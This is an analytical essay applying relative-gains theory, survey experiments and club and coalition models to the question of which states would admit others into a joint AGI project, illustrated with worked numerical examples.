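In *Motivations for Choice*, Rousseau (2002) tested the realist assumption that people are obsessed with relative gains against the liberal assumption that they often care more about absolute gains. Rousseau surveyed undergraduates at four American universities and randomly varied the partner country in a question about trade to see how much the partner's identity mattered.

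A person's choice between an even split and a larger but unequal gain helps to estimate r, the weight they give to relative gains. Suppose one deal gives each side 5, and another gives the person's country 7 and the opponent 10. By Snidal's formula, V − rW, where V is the country's own gain and W is the opponent's, the equal deal is worth 5 − 5r and the unequal one 7 − 10r. Somebody who picks the unequal deal therefore has an r below 0.4.

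But people can refuse the unequal deal without being realists. Rousseau found that people often followed other rules, such as equality. Somebody who only wants an even split would also refuse a deal that gave their own side 10 and the opponent 7, which anyone with a positive r would gladly accept. Other people focused on relative gains when they stood to gain and on absolute gains when they stood to lose.

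The weight people gave to relative gains also varied with their own beliefs, the opponent and the situation. The country whose gains they minded most was not always a military enemy. One question, which Rousseau also asked members of the public in Virginia, was about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to Russia, China, Japan or Canada. *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (Yeung and Quek, 2022) reports that respondents were more willing to accept the agreement with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan. Since Japan was an American ally and Russia the old Cold War enemy, respondents were probably thinking of economic competition rather than war. By the same reasoning, when an ally wants to join an AI coalition, the members might have a low r over military uses and a high r over profits.

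### What voters preferred

In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Mutz and Kim (2017) had each person in a national sample of 2,350 Americans read about a trade policy. The policy would either create jobs in both countries, create American jobs while the trading partner lost some, or create jobs in the partner country while the United States lost some.

Respondents cared a great deal about American jobs. More than 78% opposed a policy that would cost one American job and create 1,000 abroad. Otherwise, the effect on the partner country seemed to matter little to them. Average support for the two policies that created American jobs was 2.78 and 2.74 on a four-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance and looks like an r of about 0.

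Individual preferences differed, however. A few months earlier, Mutz and Kim had measured each person's social dominance orientation, which is a preference for hierarchy over equality between groups. People above the median preferred the policy that hurt the partner country, as did the half of the sample who believed that trade helps one country at another's expense. People below the median preferred the policy that helped both countries. In terms of the formula, some Americans have a positive r and others have a negative one because they are pleased when the partner gains too, and the two groups roughly cancel out in the average.

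Democrats were more supportive than Republicans of the policy that helped both countries and less supportive of the one that helped only the United States. An incumbent's r could therefore change at an election, though the rules of a joint AGI project might have to last for decades. People who saw trade as zero-sum also tended to be older, richer and better educated, so in those respects they resemble senior officials more than the average voter does.

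Yeung and Quek pointed out that in Mutz and Kim's experiment, the partner fell behind only by losing jobs, so sympathy for the people who lost them may have offset the wish to get ahead. They separated the two motives in a survey of 1,733 Americans recruited online in August 2018, during the trade war with China.

Some respondents read that the United States might remove import limits, which would benefit both it and its trading partner. About half of them also read that the partner would gain significantly more. Other respondents read that the United States might impose limits, which would help Americans and hurt the partner. Some of these also read that the partner's losses would be significantly greater than the American gains. The partner was either China or an unnamed "Country X". Respondents rated their support from 0 to 6.

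| Policy | Partner | Support without the extra information | Support with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits (both gain) | China | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 |
| Remove limits (both gain) | Country X | 4.89 | 4.59 | −0.29 |
| Impose limits (partner loses) | China | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 |
| Impose limits (partner loses) | Country X | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 |

The top two rows are consistent with a positive r, and they suggest that r is larger towards China than towards a country people knew nothing about. The drop for Country X is small enough that it might be due to chance. Republicans do not account for the whole effect, since support for removing limits on China still fell from 4.71 to 4.13 without them. But even the people who read that China would gain more still supported the policy on average, rating it above the midpoint of 3 during a trade war.

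Under the formula, someone with a positive r should like a policy better when it does more harm to the other side, but the respondents in the bottom two rows liked it less. Asked why, many wrote that they did not want to make foreigners suffer. Respondents did not mention retaliation more often when the foreign losses were larger, so fear of a wider trade war is an unlikely explanation.

Yeung and Quek suggest that sympathy for foreigners plays little part in how people judge a deal that would benefit both countries, because rejecting it leaves foreigners no worse off than before. Keeping a country out of an AI coalition may feel more like rejecting a deal than like doing harm. If so, voters who would object to crippling another country's economy might not object to denying it AGI.

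Yeung and Quek describe an earlier experiment by Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro that also found that the partner's identity mattered. It used twelve trade scenarios in which the partner was an ally or an enemy, and rich or poor. Americans were most supportive of restricting trade when the United States did worse than a rich enemy.

These respondents lost nothing by refusing a deal, whereas a government would. The experiments also described trade, which strengthens a rival only slowly. People who disliked a deal that was better for China might object far more strongly to sharing a technology that could be used against them within months. The surveys don't give a value for r, because they mostly described the gains in words such as "significantly greater".

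### Which countries trade with each other

Governments reveal something about their own r when they decide whom to trade with. Trade makes both partners richer, and each can spend some of its new wealth on its armed forces. This is good for a country if its partner is an ally but bad if the partner may become an enemy. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield called this effect a security externality. Using data from an 80-year period that began in 1905, they found, in Yeung and Quek's summary, that free trade was more common within military alliances than across them.

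This is what one would expect if states have a low r towards allies and a higher one towards everyone else. It is weaker evidence than the experiments in one respect, because nobody assigns allies at random. Countries that get on well may both sign alliances and lower tariffs even if they don't care about relative gains. *Defense Pacts and International Trade* (Long 2003) also points out that earlier studies of alliances and trade had produced inconsistent results.

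Morrow (1997), in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?*, doubts that concern about relative gains should block trade, even between rivals, because a state that fears its partner's gains can use some of its own to arm. Suppose a deal brings one state 10 and its rival 30, and the rival spends a fifth of its gain on weapons. The first state can match that spending with 6 and still be 4 better off than with no deal.

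If a rival spends a share m of its gain W on weapons, a state that gains V from the deal is left with V − mW. This is Snidal's formula with m in place of r. On this argument, a state should care about a rival's gain only to the extent that the rival is likely to spend it on weapons. If m is 5%, the deal leaves the state worse off only when the rival gains more than 20 times as much as it does, and if m is 50%, more than twice as much.

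This gives a rough way to think about r for different kinds of AI. A system that designs cheaper kitchens would make a rival richer, but only a small part of the extra income would go to its army. A system that finds holes in other countries' networks is a weapon, so m is close to 1. Morrow's argument also requires that the first state can buy an adequate response. A state that is years behind in AI might not be able to, however much it spent, and then a small m would understate the danger.

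Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, predicted that worries about relative gains would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War, because a country that cuts off one partner is unlikely to make itself safer when there are several great powers and alliances shift easily. He also expected countries that threaten each other most to have little to gain relative to each other from trade, and warned that economic conflict can itself make a potential enemy more dangerous. His forecast has not held for advanced chips, which the United States now restricts in order to slow Chinese AI. But his warning still applies to an AI coalition, because a state that the incumbents turn away has more reason to build a rival project.

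In more recent theory, the larger rival has the stronger reason to hold back from trade. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022) modelled two countries that divide their resources between consumption, future production and weapons in preparation for a possible war. Trade always raises both countries' current income, but the smaller country gains proportionally more and also takes advantage of its larger rival's prudence. Trade can therefore be unattractive to one side even though it would make both richer today. A leading AI power that lets in a weaker rival would be in a similar position, since the newcomer has further to catch up.

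War should be the strongest test, because each side then has a strong reason to want the other poorer. *Sleeping with the Enemy* compared trade before, during and after the fighting for seven pairs of states that fought wars after 1870. In most cases, war had no significant effect on trade. If states cared only about relative gains (r = 1), trade that benefited both sides equally would be worth nothing to either. The states that kept trading therefore either behaved as if their r was below 1 or could not stop their merchants. Seven pairs are too few to show how common such trade is.

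*Trade in War*, a book on why enemies keep trading, explains much of the variation in this trade by differences between products. A government has to weigh how quickly the enemy could turn a product into military strength against how much revenue it would lose by banning the sale.

| | Losing the revenue would do lasting damage | Losing the revenue would matter little |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy can put the product to military use quickly | Keep trading | Ban |
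| Enemy would need a long time | Keep trading | Keep trading |

Only one of the four cases ends in a ban. Model weights belong in the top row, because whoever receives them can run the model at once. Medicines that an AI helped to discover belong in the bottom row. Revenue from AI is harder to place, because it may become a large part of a leading country's income. The table implies that a government would then hesitate to cut off even an enemy.

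### One weight or many

The evidence fits a varying r, the weight given to relative gains, much better than a single r for every state. Americans minded China's gains more than those of an unnamed country, the concern for relative gains that Rousseau measured varied with the opponent and the situation, and even enemies at war let some goods through. People also differ from one another. An economic model of an AI coalition that gives every member the same r towards every other state will therefore misjudge which states get in. A more realistic model would use a separate r for each pair of states, and a higher r for model weights and weapons than for medicines.

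We can only guess how much higher r is towards a rival than towards an ally, but the difference can decide whether an applicant is admitted. Suppose an applicant would gain 10 from joining and would bring an incumbent 3 in money, chips and talent. If the incumbent counts a fraction r of the applicant's gain as its own loss, admitting the applicant is worth 3 − 1 = 2 to it when r is 0.1, and 3 − 5 = −2 when r is 0.5. The incumbent gains from admitting the applicant if r is below 0.3. The studies suggest that r is more likely to be below 0.3 for a close ally than for China, but they cannot show whether it is for either.

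## What one more member costs the others

An incumbent considering one applicant can compare what the applicant would bring with what the applicant would gain. But in a club of several states, a new member also changes what the other incumbents get, which matters to a state that cares about relative gains.

The simplest way to extend Snidal's formula from two states to many is for each incumbent to subtract r times the average gain of all the others from its own. An incumbent then wants to admit an applicant only if

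rise in its own benefit > r × rise in the average gain of all other states

The right-hand side is the dilution, or the cost to the incumbent of its lost standing.

### A club in a world of ten states

In this hypothetical example, the world has ten states. Each member of a club of k states gets 20k − k², and outsiders get 0. A state that builds AGI alone gets 19, two partners get 36 each, and the members of a club of all ten get 100 each.

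The 20k stands for what members gain by pooling money, chips and talent. The k² stands for the costs of a bigger club, such as slower decisions and more leaks. This shape is common in the economics of clubs, which goes back to a 1965 theory by James Buchanan. Joshi (2024) explains in *Fear of exclusion* that members who split the cost of a shared good benefit from each newcomer until the club gets too crowded. Her example is a gym, where a few other people help with motivation but too many cause long waits.

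Suppose seven states are in the club and an eighth applies. Admitting it would raise each incumbent's benefit by 5, from 91 to 96, and the newcomer's from 0 to 96. The nine states other than a given incumbent would gain 126 in total (5 for each of the six other incumbents and 96 for the newcomer), or 14 on average. That incumbent therefore wants the eighth member only if 5 is more than 14r, so r must be below about 0.36.

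| Applicant | Rise in each incumbent's own benefit | Rise in the average gain of the other nine states | Incumbents admit it if r is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 17 | 4.0 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 3rd | 15 | 7.3 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 4th | 13 | 10.0 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 5th | 11 | 12.0 | below 0.92 |
| 6th | 9 | 13.3 | below 0.68 |
| 7th | 7 | 14.0 | below 0.50 |
| 8th | 5 | 14.0 | below 0.36 |
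| 9th | 3 | 13.3 | below 0.23 |
| 10th | 1 | 12.0 | below 0.08 |

The incumbents want all ten states in the club when r is 0. They stop at eight members when r is 0.25, at six or seven when it is 0.5 (they are indifferent about the seventh), and at four when it is 1.

So concern for relative gains does stop the club growing early, and earlier as r rises. But even at r = 1, a state would rather have three partners than build AGI alone, because its lead over the average is 43 in a club of four and only 19 on its own. Its partners gain as much as it does, but the six states outside gain nothing.

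### The same club in a larger world

The table gives the coalition size that incumbents prefer as the number of states in the world changes and the payoffs stay the same. It helps explain why Snidal found that the concern weakens as the number of states grows.

| States in the world | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 or 7 | 4 |
| 20 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 50 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
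| 100 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Ten is the best size for the members in every row except the top one, because crowding makes members worse off in a larger club. In a world of 100 states, incumbents with an r of 0.5 keep admitting members until there are ten. The eighth member still brings the other 99 states a total gain of 126, but that averages only 1.3 each. Each incumbent gives up its lead over one state and extends its lead over the 92 still outside.

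This result depends heavily on the assumption that a state minds the average gain of the others. If it minded their total gain, the number of states in the world would make no difference, and incumbents would want only one partner at r = 0.25 and none at r = 0.5. If it minded only the largest gain among the others, a third or fourth member would not lower its standing, since the second member would already gain just as much. The club would then grow to ten as long as r was below 0.81, and above that a state would prefer to build AGI alone.

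The result also depends on outsiders getting nothing. *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, a project listed in CORDIS, the European Commission's record of research projects, objected that Snidal had modelled only two cooperating states with others looking on, and that his conclusion is wrong for public goods when many states cooperate. The evidence for this claim was a master's dissertation, but simple arithmetic gives it some support. Suppose a state can give up 2 to create a public good worth 3 to every state. If r is 0, the state gains 1 and creates the good. If r is 0.5, it subtracts half of the others' average gain, which is 3 whether there are two states or 200. The project is then worth 3 − 2 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the state drops it. A larger number of states therefore reduces incumbents' concern only about benefits they can keep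 inside the club.

Snidal thought that concern for relative gains could still affect the pattern of cooperation when a small number of states are the most central. That describes advanced AI quite well, since two of the world's almost 200 states, the United States and China, have most of the computing capacity and the best models. If each measures itself mainly against the other, the row for 100 states does not apply. With only two states and the payoffs above, the second gets in only if r is below 0.47.

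### When only one state is a rival

An average weights a harmless state's gain the same as an enemy's. The surveys and the trade data both suggested that people and governments treat the two differently. So suppose that nine of the ten states regard the tenth as a rival, and that none of the nine minds what the other eight gain.

A club of the nine brings each member 99. Admitting the rival would raise this to 100, but each incumbent would then subtract r times the rival's gain of 100, leaving it worse off for any r above 0.01. The club therefore grows to nine and leaves the rival out, whether r is 0.02 or 1. With the same payoffs, incumbents who cared about the average stopped at four when r was 1. Concern about relative gains that focuses on one state therefore affects which states stay outside much more than how many.

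The rival is easy to leave out here because a tenth member adds only 1 to each member's benefit. A real rival might add much more, since it could have the world's second-largest stock of AI chips or be running a competing project that makes everybody cut corners on safety. If its entry raised each member's benefit from 99 to 132, the incumbents would want it to join as long as r was below 0.25.

Governments do seem to choose partners this way. Davis (2025), in *Who Joins the Club?*, argues that membership of international organisations depends less on technical qualifications than on strategic alignment with powerful states. Founders write flexible accession rules so that they can decide case by case. For her book *Discriminatory Clubs*, she gathered the membership provisions of more than 300 organisations and found such selection even in some that claim to be universal. This doesn't show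 that the members feared what outsiders would gain, because states also find it easier to coordinate policy with their friends and would probably start with them even if r were 0.

Excluding rivals can still produce a small club if states disagree about who the rivals are. Suppose the ten states form five hostile pairs, and each state minds only its own enemy's gain, with an r of 0.5. If every incumbent has a veto, the club stops at five members, one from each pair, who get 75 each. A sixth member would be the enemy of one incumbent, whose payoff would fall to 84 − 42 = 42.

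Now suppose a majority is enough to admit a new member. The sixth state gets in by four votes to one, because its entry raises the value of the outcome from 75 to 84 for the four incumbents who have no quarrel with it. The seventh through tenth get in the same way, each over one incumbent's objection. Each of the ten members then shares the club with its enemy, and the outcome is worth 100 − 50 = 50 to each of them, so all five founders would have done better to admit no one. States that foresaw this would insist on a veto, and a club that gives every founder a veto may stay much smaller than any of its members would like.

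### Grieco's objection

In Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. He called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other important reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains. Snidal defended his analysis and added another proof that concern about relative gains weakens as the number of states grows, without the assumptions Grieco objected to.

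The club example makes two assumptions that a realist could reasonably dispute. One is that all members gain equally. If the eighth member gained twice as much as the others, incumbents in a world of ten states would admit it only if r was below 0.20, down from 0.36 with equal gains. In a world of 100 states, they would still admit it at any r. Unequal gains make incumbents more selective, but a large number of states still weakens the concern, which is consistent with Snidal's reply.

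The other assumption, that a state worries equally about every other state, matters much more. If there is a single rival, the number of harmless states makes no difference. In a world of 100 states, the incumbents could fill all ten places without the rival, and would have a reason to keep it out at any r above 0. Grieco had allowed for this by assuming that states worry less about allies. Both sides can therefore be right, because the concern weakens when the extra states are ones nobody fears, but harmless states don't make an incumbent less worried about the one it does fear.

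### Counting gains in percentages

Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, disputed two other assumptions behind Snidal's result. He argued that states compare percentage gains, so a small country that gains the same amount as a large one has gained more by that measure. He also pointed out that the number of states now grows when existing states break up, as the Soviet Union did. On these assumptions, he showed that concern for relative gains can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions as the number of states increases.

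A simplified hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Two states each have a strength of 100, and a deal would bring each of them 2. The deal is worth 2 − 2r to the first state. Then the second state breaks up into ten states with a strength of 10 each, and the first makes the same deal with one of them.

| | Average gain of the other states | Worth of the deal to the first state |
|---|---|---|
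| Before the breakup | 2 | 2 − 2r |
| After it, in absolute terms | 0.2 | 2 − 0.2r |
| After it, in percentages | 2% | 2 − 2r |

In absolute terms, the worry has almost disappeared, because only one state in ten has gained 2. But that state has grown by 20%, so the ten have grown by 2% on average, the same as the state they replaced would have. So the tenfold increase in the number of states has not changed the first state's calculation.

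Both of Mosher's assumptions are needed here. If ten new states of strength 100 appeared instead, the partner would grow by 2%, the average would fall to 0.2%, and Snidal's result would hold again.

Founding an AI coalition doesn't break up any states, so the relevant part of Mosher's argument is his use of percentages. Equal access to AGI might double a poor country's income while adding a tenth to a rich one's. By Mosher's measure, the poor country has gained much more, so small, poor applicants should worry incumbents more than their size suggests. This seems right for a country that is close enough to catch up, but not for one with a hundredth of the leader's strength, which would still have only about a fiftieth after doubling. Percentages are probably a good guide to how the United States would see gains by China, but a poor guide to how it would see gains by Ghana.

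### Discriminatory clubs

Costello (1996), in *Impure Public-Goods, Relative Gains, and International-Cooperation*, combined relative gains with the theory of clubs. Theories of international cooperation had long assumed that it produces public goods, an assumption that critics had seriously weakened. Costello proposed treating cooperative arrangements as "discriminatory clubs", whose members may have to compete for the benefits. In his model, members care about relative *net* gains, where a state's net gain is its benefits minus its share of the costs. He applied the model to a hypothetical trade case to predict which states the others would exclude and how the members would divide the gains.

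Net gains matter for admission because an applicant can reduce its own by paying to get in. Take the club of seven in a world of ten states that mind the average, with r at 0.5. Letting in the eighth state is a net loss of 2 to each incumbent, since 5 is 2 less than half of 14. Outside the club, the applicant has nothing and minds the gains of the seven members, so its position is worth −35. Inside, its position is worth 59. The applicant therefore gains 94 by joining while each incumbent loses 2, which leaves plenty of room for a bargain.

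An entry fee of 14, divided equally among the incumbents, is just enough for them to admit the newcomer, which still keeps 82 of its 96. The ninth state would have to pay about 28 and the tenth about 43, and both would still gain substantially from joining. With entry fees, incumbents who would have stopped at six or seven members admit every state. The club's size was limited only because applicants could not compensate the incumbents for their lost standing.

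This is encouraging, but it probably works better for money than for power. An applicant that pays half its gains in cash has half as much left to spend on weapons. If it gains the weights of a model that can find holes in other countries' networks, a cash fee leaves it just as dangerous. The fee would have to include some of the power itself, such as control over the chips that run the model.

Incumbents sometimes accept dilution and regret it. *The Cooptation Dilemma* (Heinkelmann-Wild et al., 2024) describes how this can happen to a leading liberal power, and uses the pattern to explain why the United States has turned against the trade order it built. In its account, the leading power begins with exclusive international institutions, which keep it in control. When excluded states challenge these institutions, it lets them in to contain the challenge, and its relative control shrinks.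 To make up for the loss, it sponsors new, more exclusive institutions and drifts away from the old ones.

This suggests that the number of formal members in an AGI project may be a poor guide to who shares the newest technology. A founder that regretted admitting a thirtieth member could keep the thirty-member project going and train its next model with four close allies, but it could not take back what it had already shared.

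### Clubs that let in too many

So far, incumbents have erred on the side of keeping states out. In Manzini and Mariotti's model (*A “Tragedy of the Clubs”*, 2002), coalitions instead admit more members than is good for the group. The players form a coalition to produce an excludable good and bargain over how to divide the surplus. Social norms and self-interest combine to make this excess membership pervasive.

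The following example is simpler than their game and shows just one way bargaining over shares can have this effect. Take the same payoffs in a larger world, and suppose that nobody cares about relative gains. A club of 13 gives each member 91, or 1,183 in total. A fourteenth member would reduce this to 84 each, or 1,176 in total, so its entry would do more harm than good overall. But the applicant would gain 84, and it can offer 8 each to seven of the 13 incumbents. Those seven lose 7 from the crowding, gain 8 from the payment, and vote yes. The applicant pays 56 and keeps 28. The other six incumbents lose 7 each and cannot prevent it.

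If all 13 members had a veto, the applicant would have to compensate every one of them, which would cost at least 91, more than the 84 it would gain. Excess entry in this example therefore depends on majority voting and on payments that go only to those who vote in favour. Both are plausible for an AGI project. A rich applicant could offer to build data centres in some member countries, and their governments might overlook the extra risk of the model's weights leaking, since all the members would share that risk.

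Bargaining does not always lead to large clubs. Joshi reviews a 1993 model by Chatterjee and colleagues in which players bargain over a surplus they can divide freely. Coalitions can be too small or agreement can come late, depending largely on the order in which players make offers. In a 1998 model by Seidmann and Winter, players end up in the grand coalition if they can renegotiate, but may not otherwise. If that carries over to states, a founding treaty that members can reopen is more likely to gain members than one that settles everything at the start.

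In Joshi's own model, a club can stay at the wrong size even if no member cares about relative gains and there is nothing to bargain over. Her players are identical and care only about how many members their club has, and one size is best for everybody. Nobody can join a club without its members' consent, but players can leave for a new club and can't sign binding contracts to stay. Clubs of the best size form when the game has a known last round, but clubs of the wrong size can form and last when it goes on indefinitely and the players are patient. She calls the reason fear of exclusion. If players believe that the best club won't survive, each worries about its place in whatever comes next and prefers a secure place in a second-best club.

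In the ten-state example, suppose r is 0 and everybody expects a club of ten to shrink soon to seven. A state that joins the club of ten gets 100 for a while, and then has a 70% chance of a place worth 91 and a 30% chance of nothing, an average of 64. If it is offered a place in a club of seven today, it can get 91 for good. Seven patient states would accept this offer, although they would all have preferred a club of ten that lasted.

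From the outside, such a club would look the same as one whose members are guarding their standing. Observers could distinguish the two if a treaty ruled out expulsion and the members believed in it. The club whose members fear expulsion could then grow to ten, while incumbents with an r of 0.5 towards the average state would still stop at six or seven.

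## Rival blocs and the size of a winning coalition

The states that an AI coalition turns away can form a coalition of their own. Existing members then have to compare admitting an applicant with having it join a rival coalition. The closest formal parallel is a model from industrial economics in which firms cooperate to cut their costs and then compete for the same customers.

### Associations of competing firms

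Bloch (1995), in *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies*, modelled firms that form associations, such as joint research ventures, and then all sell in the same market. Each member's unit cost falls by a fixed amount for every firm in its association. Members still compete with one another, as states in a joint AGI project would if they shared a model and then used it to win each other's export customers.

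When all the firms are alike, as Belleflamme (1998) sets out in *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms*, a firm's profit rises with a score that comes to

(n + 1)a − S

where n is the number of firms, a is the size of the firm's own association, and S is the sum of the squared sizes of all the associations. S measures how far costs have fallen across the whole industry. In an association of five, for example, the costs of five firms each fall by 5, or 25 in all. A higher S hurts a firm because its competitors become cheaper.

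With seven firms in a single association, each scores 8 × 7 − 49 = 7. If five join and the other two form a pair, each of the five scores 8 × 5 − (25 + 4) = 11, and each of the pair scores 8 × 2 − 29 = −13. (A negative score is not a loss. In a market where a score of 0 means a profit of 39, a score of 11 means 58, 7 means 51 and −13 means 21.)

If the five let the pair in, each of the five would save only 2 more per unit, while each newcomer would save 5 more. How much the five gain by stopping at five depends on what the outsiders do.

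| Size of the main association | Member's score if outsiders stay single | Member's score if outsiders form one association | Outsider's score in that association |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | −1 | 7 |
| 4 | 13 | 7 | −1 |
| 5 | 13 | 11 | −13 |
| 6 | 11 | 11 | −29 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | no outsiders |

If outsiders never cooperated, members would prefer an association of four or five. But two outsiders facing an association of five each score −13 if they form a pair and −19 if they stay apart, so they have good reason to cooperate. If they do, members prefer an association of five or six.

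With n firms, the preferred size of the main association is about (n + 2)/2 if the outsiders stay single and (3n + 1)/4 if they form one rival association. For 100 firms, those sizes are 51 and about 75. The prospect of a rival association makes the main one larger because outsiders who cooperate become much stronger competitors as their number grows. Two firms in a rival association add 4 to S, and four firms add 16.

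In Bloch's model, firms form associations one after another. *Networks of Collaboration in Oligopoly* (Goyal and Joshi, 2000) describes his result as two blocs of unequal size, with about three quarters of the firms in the larger one. Bloch also found the outcome inefficient. With the pair outside in the seven-firm example, total profits are about 333, compared with 355 when everyone is in one association, and customers pay higher prices.

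The score is closely linked to the relative-gains weight, r. It equals seven times the difference between the firm's own cost saving and 6/7 of the other firms' average saving. A firm that cares only about its profit therefore behaves like a state with an r of about 0.86 towards the average of the others. This supports Powell's view that worry about relative gains can come from the situation. The parallel is limited, however, because states compete for only some of what AGI would bring. For example, two members' aircraft makers may compete for the same orders, but their hospitals don't.

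### Who controls entry

The excluded firms would like to join. If one of the pair joined the five, its score would rise from −13 to 11, and the five would be no worse off. The last firm, now alone, would have a score of −29. Joining would raise its score to 7 but lower each of the six members' scores from 11 to 7, so they will refuse if they control entry, as they do under exclusive membership.

Under open membership, an association can't refuse new members, and Belleflamme shows that when firms are alike, the only stable outcome is a single association of all of them. Any other arrangement is unstable because a firm gains by moving to an association at least as large as its own. No firm leaves the association of all seven, since its payoff would fall from 7 to −29. Sang-Seung Yi reached the same result in 1997 with a very similar model.

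The founders of an AGI project might accept open membership if they were unsure of their own place in an exclusive one. A firm with an equal chance of being any of the seven firms would expect a profit of about 48 if two were left out, and 51 if none were. A state that already leads in AI is not unsure of its place, so it lacks this reason to accept open membership.

Belleflamme's main point is that the open-membership result depends on the firms being equal. In his example with four firms, each member of a firm's association reduces that firm's unit cost by 1 for the first firm, 3 for the second, 5 for the third and 6 for the fourth. The only stable outcome is an association of the three firms that benefit most, with the first firm alone. The first firm is free to join, but although joining would cut its own unit cost by 3 more, it would also cut its competitors' by 3, 5 and 6 more, and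 the first firm's score would fall from −38 to −40.

If the second firm's benefit is 2 instead of 3, no arrangement is stable. Starting from the association of three, the second firm leaves to pair up with the first. The third firm then gains by joining them, and the fourth follows. Once all four are together, the first firm does better alone, so it leaves and the cycle starts again.

A state with few chips and engineers might similarly turn down an invitation to an AI coalition, because its money or minerals could help competing members more than access to the coalition's AI would help it. Open membership therefore doesn't guarantee that every state joins, even when the coalition harms those outside it.

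Belleflamme also considers two associations of different kinds, where firms differ in which kind they prefer and each firm's taste is a number from 0 to 1. With seven firms and an average taste of 0.5, a single association cannot last if one firm's taste is below about 0.18 and another's is above about 0.82. When two associations form, the members of each all prefer its kind more strongly than any non-member does. If the associations were American-led and Chinese-led blocs, states would sort themselves by which bloc they felt closer to.

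Firms seem to care who else is in their alliance. Belleflamme describes a 1995 study in which Robert Axelrod and colleagues examined nine computer companies choosing in 1988 between two alliances, each backing its own standard for the Unix operating system. They assumed that a company prefers a large alliance, which is more likely to establish its standard, but wants to avoid its rivals, especially close ones. A model built on these assumptions gave a good estimate of the alliances that formed. Nine companies are a small sample, but the same two motives would apply to a state choosing between AI blocs. It might turn down the larger bloc if its main enemy were already a member.

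The size of a stable coalition also depends on how the coalition affects outsiders. Stable coalitions tend to be small when they benefit outsiders, as climate treaties do, because outsiders can free-ride, and large when they harm outsiders, who then have a reason to join. Eyckmans and Finus (2009) find this pattern in the literature on coalitions in general.

AI coalitions could have both effects, depending on how much leaks out. In *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers*, Yi (1998) found that when firms' research benefits outsiders a great deal, free-riding makes a coalition of all the firms rare, whether membership is open or exclusive. If it remains easy to steal model weights or copy a model through its outputs, an AI coalition will have less to protect but also fewer applicants.

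### When only the leaders win

In Goyal and Joshi's model, firms cooperate in pairs instead of large groups. Each link lowers both partners' costs, and a firm can form one without its other partners' permission. In an ordinary market, if cooperation costs little, every firm ends up linked to every other.

This result differs from Bloch's because of what a newcomer receives. With seven firms, a new link adds 7 to a firm's score by lowering its own costs and subtracts 1 because its partner's costs fall too. In Bloch's model, the seventh firm to join an association gets help from all six members and becomes a much stronger competitor. Incumbents who would refuse a new member might therefore still agree to a research project with it, as long as the project did not give it what the other members had shared.

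Goyal and Joshi also model a patent race, in which only the firms with the lowest costs have a chance of winning and the other firms get nothing. With four or more firms, the stable outcome is one group of at least three firms, all linked to each other, and every other firm is isolated.

Suppose three of the seven firms in a race have formed such a group, so each has two links. An outsider that links with one of them, or with another outsider, has only one link and still can't win, so the link isn't worth even a small cost. A group of only two would not be safe, because two outsiders could match it with a single link.

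With seven firms, any group of three or more is stable, so the group's size may depend on who starts first. Outsiders might stay out of an AI race even if nobody turned them away, because limited cooperation with one member would not be enough to catch up. But Goyal and Joshi test stability by adding one link at a time. Four outsiders who all linked up at once would have three links each and would beat a group of three, whose members have two each. A large enough set of excluded states could do the same if they could coordinate.

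### Riker's size principle

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker gave a reason for coalitions to stay small, which he called the size principle. If the winners divide a fixed prize taken from the losers, and everybody knows what it takes to win, a coalition will stop growing once it is just large enough to win, because any further member would take a share and add nothing.

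If seven equal states compete for a prize of 100 and any four can win it, four winners get 25 each. Five would get 20 each, and all seven about 14. (In fact there would be no losers to take the prize from if all seven joined, which makes the largest coalition even less attractive.)

Riker expected larger coalitions when states are unsure how many members they need. Suppose four states have a 60% chance of winning, five have a 90% chance, and six are certain to win. If members split the prize equally, each can expect 15% of it in a coalition of four, 18% in a coalition of five and about 17% in a coalition of six, so the coalition grows to five. Nobody knows how many chips or researchers it would take to stay ahead in AI, so a cautious coalition would want more than it expects to need.

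The principle also depends on the prize being fixed. If a fifth member brought enough chips to raise the prize from 100 to 130, each member would get 26 instead of 25, so the other four would welcome the newcomer. Power over outsiders is close to a fixed prize, but new medicines and economic growth are not. The size principle therefore applies best to an AI coalition whose main purpose is domination.

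When states differ in strength, the smallest winning coalition may exclude the strongest one. Suppose four states have strengths of 35, 30, 25 and 10, a coalition needs more than half of the total to win, and the winners share the prize in proportion to their strength. The smallest winning coalition is the pair with strengths of 30 and 25, which leaves out the strongest state because that state would take the largest share. A leading AI power could be left out in the same way.

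But once that pair has won, the stronger member can take the whole prize from the weaker one. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) therefore require a ruling coalition to be strong enough to beat any challenger and also to contain no group that could break away and become the new ruling coalition.

Adding the weakest state solves the problem in this example. The three states then have a combined strength of 65, and none has more than half of it. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would refuse because the stronger could then dominate it. The coalition therefore has three members, although two would have been enough to win.

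The founders of an AGI project have a reason to admit small states that bring little money or technology, because those states' votes could keep any one founder from dominating the others. This would not work if one member held all the chips and model weights, since the others could outvote it but not stop it.

### Allies that raise a bloc's standing

Concern for relative gains can make a coalition larger if the incumbents are mainly worried about a rival outside it. Despite its computing capacity, the United States depends on other countries to make the hardware. Dutch machines print the circuits of the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of those chips and the memory that goes with them. Bringing these countries into a bloc secures the bloc's supply and can limit its rival's.

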